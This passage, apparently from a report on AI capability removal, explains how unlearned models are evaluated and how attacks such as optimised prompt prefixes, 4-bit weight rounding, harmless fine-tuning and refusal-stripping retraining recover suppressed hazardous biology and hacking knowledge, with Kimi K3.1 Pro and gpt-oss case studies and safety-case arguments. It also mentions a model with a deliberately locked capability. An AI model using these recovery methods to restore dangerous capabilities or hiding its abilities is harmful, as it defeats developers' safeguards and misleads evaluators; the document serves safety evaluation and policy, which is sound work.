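Even a well-designed recovery attempt needs a sound way to score the result, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions are seriously flawed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

So 25% may be the wrong target for a model that has lost the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had little of it to begin with, scored 40% and 41% on the full set. Several of the unlearned models in the earlier table scored between 24% and 29%. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different models, but scores that low suggest that unlearning also disrupted how the models answer questions.

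To find the questions with shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the four options without the question. Each model still answered 50% to 55% of the questions correctly. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, more than twice the number expected if their successes had been unrelated, so they were probably using many of the same clues. The researchers removed those 405 questions, leaving 868. This may have removed slightly too many, because a model that knows the subject can sometimes pick out the only true statement among the options without seeing the question.

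The second set, in which the model judges each answer separately, has 1,076 questions. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make sense only when the model sees all the options together, such as those where one option is "both A and C". The table shows how far scores fall on the two corrected sets.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 without shortcuts | 1,076 with separate answers |
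|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Gemma scores eight or nine points higher than the unfiltered model when it can compare the answer options, but the two models tie when it can't. Much of Gemma's lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

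Test results also depend on how researchers read the model's answers. Feng and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with an optimised prefix and scored the same questions in two ways. The model scored 53.9% when they took whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when it wrote its own answers. The higher score may be evidence that some information survived, if the prefix didn't supply it, but the written answers are closer to what a person misusing the model would get.

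Written answers can make a capability look absent when it is still there, because a model may retain the knowledge but fail to give the right option in the requested form. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* therefore compares written answers with the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and stating how much information the test itself could have given the model.

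### From test scores to dangerous ability

WMDP tests a model's knowledge of facts related to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues note that real assistance may also require a model to interpret images or use tools over many steps.

Che and colleagues compared WMDP scores with results on a separate test of hazardous biology abilities from the UK AI Security Institute. Across their 65 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so WMDP scores account for about 41% of the variation in the other test. All the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned the same material, and the relationship may differ for other models. The amount a model regained on WMDP after an attack generally did not predict its result on the institute's test well, after the researchers controlled for its original WMDP score. Attacks that used pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text were partial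 exceptions.

A recovered WMDP score is good evidence that a treatment hid facts, but weaker evidence that the model has become dangerous again. Longer practical tasks would measure the danger better, but they would make removal harder to test. Practice on one task helps with the next, so Deeb and Roger's separation of facts no longer works. For such skills, probably the best test is to give the same practice to the treated model and to a model never trained on the skill, then compare how fast they improve.

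## What a developer can claim after removing a capability

Developers run these tests because they have to decide whether to release a model. They can support that decision with a safety case, a kind of structured argument that several British industries already use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the format to AI and sorts the possible arguments into four types. The inability argument suits a removed capability. In it, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

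For a model that has gone through pruning, filtering or unlearning, the argument needs five premises:

1. The model fails tests of the dangerous capability.
2. The tests would have found the capability if the model had it.
3. The model that people use is the one the developer tested.
4. Users cannot restore the capability cheaply.
5. A model without the capability is safe enough to release.

If any of these five is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a developer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

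### What each premise takes

Asking a model to build a weapon is unsafe, so evaluators use substitute tasks, such as answering questions about weapon development. Clymer and colleagues want substitutes that any model capable of the dangerous task could do, so that a model that fails them can't do it either. WMDP's biology questions don't fully meet this requirement, because a model can fail them and still use hazardous information that someone pastes into the prompt.

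To find hidden abilities, Clymer and colleagues would fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the test tasks and then test it again. They trust this more than reinforcement learning, which needs some early successes to reward, as Greenblatt and colleagues showed with their locked maths model. Fine-tuning can also miss an ability, for instance if there are too few demonstrations or if the model would do the task in a way they don't show. Because a failed recovery attempt leaves some doubt, Clymer and colleagues also want the model to fail easier versions of the tasks, by a wide enough margin that better prompts or better software around the model won't make it succeed.

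The third premise matters because developers often test one version of a model and ship another. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can bring back unlearned material, so a company that serves a model at 4 bits has to test it at 4 bits.

Users may be able to restore a capability cheaply even after it has truly been removed, because teaching it to a model that never had it can cost very little. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that less than $100 of computing would undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter, although the filtered models lacked most of the knowledge. To claim that users can't restore a capability cheaply, a developer has to show separately that teaching it from scratch is expensive.

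The last premise is partly a judgement about the world outside the model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, object that much dangerous knowledge is dual-use. The same facts about software flaws help both attackers and defenders, so removing them harms both. They also point out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful. Deleting only the obviously dangerous facts would leave those pieces in place, while deleting the pieces as well would damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology or programming. The experiments partly support this. When Jin and colleagues deleted the experts that held hazardous biology, their model lost a good deal of harmless biology and still scored far above chance on the hazardous questions.

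### Who can change the weights

How many of these premises a developer can defend depends heavily on what users can do to the model.

| Premise | Website or programming interface | Fine-tuning service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails the tests | The developer can check at any time | The developer can check each customer's version | The developer can check before release |
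| The tests would have found the capability | They must cover prompts and tools | They must also cover retraining | They must cover any change to the weights |
| The tested model is the one in use | True if the developer tests the version it serves | True only if the developer tests again after each customer's training | False as soon as somebody alters it |
| Users cannot restore the capability cheaply | Plausible, even for a hidden capability | Doubtful for a hidden capability | Usually false for a hidden capability, and uncertain for a removed one |
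| The model is safe enough without it | Filters and monitoring can help | Filters and monitoring can help | It must be true without filters or monitoring |

A fine-tuning service lets customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can screen that data for hazardous text, but harmless text undid much of the unlearning in tests by Łucki and colleagues and by Che and colleagues. A customer improving an assistant for a biology class could accidentally restore hazardous knowledge. Testing every customer's model after training is a better safeguard than screening the data, and the developer can automate the tests.

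Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke its certification if new evidence undermines it. But revoking certification doesn't affect model weights that people have already downloaded. So if a developer releases the weights, the safety margin has to be wide enough on the day of release to cover recovery methods that nobody has invented yet.

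### When suppression is enough

Clymer and colleagues list unlearning as support for control arguments, not inability arguments. A control argument holds that a model is safe because of measures around it, and these arguments rest on the assumption that the weights are secure. On that view, a developer who has used unlearning on a topic should also keep checking that the model hasn't relearned it.

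Suppressing a capability is still useful when a company keeps its model's weights private. The company needs people who misuse its service to fail, or to take long enough that somebody notices. Circuit breaking did well by that measure in Che and colleagues' tests, because only attacks on the hidden states or weights defeated it, and someone typing into a website can't make those attacks. Prompts alone recovered noticeably more from the model treated with ELM, so the protection depends on the method.

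Suppression also does less harm when it turns out to be a mistake. If the developer has hidden a skill that security teams need, it can offer them the original model under supervision and give everyone else the suppressed one. That answers part of Barez and colleagues' objection, at least for developers willing to vet their users. Input and output filters can catch some of what suppression misses, and the developer can close an account after repeated attempts to elicit the hidden skill.

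A control argument fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief is then in the same position as anyone who downloads an open model.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and argue that neither can substitute for the other. Suppression leaves the information in the weights. Removing particular training examples doesn't stop a model from producing something similar, because it can generalise from what remains. Neither gives the developer control over what people do with an output that looks harmless. The paper is largely about policy, where lawmakers and companies may expect unlearning to settle questions of privacy and copyright as well as safety, but a safety case needs the same distinction. A developer's claim that users couldn't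 get certain information out of the service with any attack the developer tried can be true and worth making even if the model still holds all of that information.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A recent release shows how far a developer's actual claim can be from a claim of inability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 23 October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were available on Hugging Face by early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which means the company continued training an existing model rather than starting from random weights.

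During that training the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with them left in, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model solves a task if, within three attempts, it gets the target program to run code the model chose.

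The first column of scores comes from that test, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The other two columns come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, as reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Moonshot's exploit test | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
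| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 41% | 58% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% | 64% | 95% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 57% | – |

An inability argument fails here because the released model passes most of the tests. Removing the material reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

Even that is uncertain. Moonshot's four scores correspond to 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21, which suggests that the test had only 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data removal, a difference that could easily be luck. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is much harder to explain by chance. The scores are good evidence that the new model is far better at hacking than the old one, but only weak evidence that removing the data had any effect.

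Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It doesn't claim that the model is incapable. Maier adds that the company ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists comparison with other systems as a legitimate basis for a safety case, alongside direct estimates of risk.

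As a comparison, the claim has mixed support. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored one task above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and one task below it afterward. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi seven points above DeepSeek, though it may have tested a different build of the DeepSeek model. Government evaluators in the US and Britain have compared the older K3 with closed models. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. That gap can't be assumed to hold for K3.1 Pro, which scores far higher than K3 on all three tests in the table.

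Moonshot kept the security material out of the new training, so whatever the model would have learned from it may be absent rather than hidden. But the company filtered only the later stages, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The model also kept its general coding ability, which should make the missing skill easier to teach. A relearning test could measure how much training the released model needs to match the unfiltered version, but none seems to have been published by early December 2026.

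Size is one practical obstacle to retraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face labels the files as 8-bit, and at one byte per weight they would take up about 2.8 terabytes. Retraining a network that large needs far more hardware than retraining the small models used in most relearning experiments, which would stop a hobbyist but probably not a well-funded group.

The label also matters for knowing whether the tested model is the one in use. Artificial Analysis published its scores before Moonshot released the weights, so it tested the version on Moonshot's service. Anyone who relies on those scores, or on the 81%, needs to know whether that version ran at the same precision as the downloadable one.

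### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Moonshot's published scores describe the model as released, whereas OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could turn a model into. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and will spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

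The researchers first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe prompts, which left its general ability intact. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at biology with a web browser and at hacking contests in a simulated computer. They did not release the retrained versions.

On one biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After retraining, it scored above the human experts, so a developer would have been wrong to conclude from the zero that the model couldn't answer. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the retrained model still scored below experts.

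OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1.

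Retraining hardly improved the model at hacking. Its score on professional-level contests rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up on promising ideas, which had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many tries would be feasible against a private copy of software but conspicuous against a live system.

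This is much better evidence for an inability argument than a low score on the released model, because it tests directly whether users could bring the capability out. It isn't conclusive, because most of the retraining was reinforcement learning, and by Clymer and colleagues' standard, its failure is weaker evidence of inability. Training the model to imitate successful solutions didn't help with hacking either, however. Wallace and colleagues also note that their training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They ran their evaluations on a near-final version of the model.

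OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains for safety and that an attacker may gain little by restoring the data. Both conclusions are plausible. Halving a dataset is also a far weaker step than trying to delete every relevant document, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because a fact that appears in many places will survive halving. The comparison is also poorly controlled, since the two models differ in other ways.

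OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss also rested partly on a comparison with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near its level, so publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated the added risk.

They warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each release is only a little more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can become very dangerous without any single step looking alarming. The warning applies at least as strongly to Moonshot's rule, because a limit set by slightly older closed models rises as closed models improve.

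Arguments from inability also work only for a limited time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that early safety cases will depend on them and later ones will need other arguments, because models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. The developers of one open-weight model could get it to solve almost nothing in hacking tests on realistic networks. A little over a year later, another open-weight model exploited most of the real flaws in its developer's test. The two tests differ, so the results don't measure a trend, but an inability argument would be hard to make for the later model. Clymer and colleagues' later types of argument, control and trustworthiness, both assume secure weights, so they can't easily replace inability arguments once anyone can download the model.

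### What the rules ask for

Companies that train the most capable models can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must evaluate a model using methods, such as fine-tuning, that are strong enough to bring out what it can do. Their safeguards must hold up under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and they must take into account how they will distribute the model. For open weights, testing with prompts alone is therefore hard to defend. The same duties seem to require testing a quantized version whenever the developer expects people to run the model that way, but that is an interpretation of general wording.

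OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets a similar standard for open releases. Testing should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning". OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed versions that OpenAI had retrained and concluded they did not reach the "High" level in either field. Pruning and rounding are also feasible modifications, and they take less effort than that retraining.

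According to Baptista, China's draft export controls from October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. It is unclear how they would treat a model that keeps its general coding skills but has had part of its security training removed, which matters to Moonshot.

People who modify a model after release have fewer duties. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who alters a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's obligations only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A $100 fine-tuning run uses far less than that, and rounding the weights uses almost none. The original developer therefore remains responsible for testing the low-compute changes that most often bring hidden capabilities back, and has to do so before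 releasing the weights.
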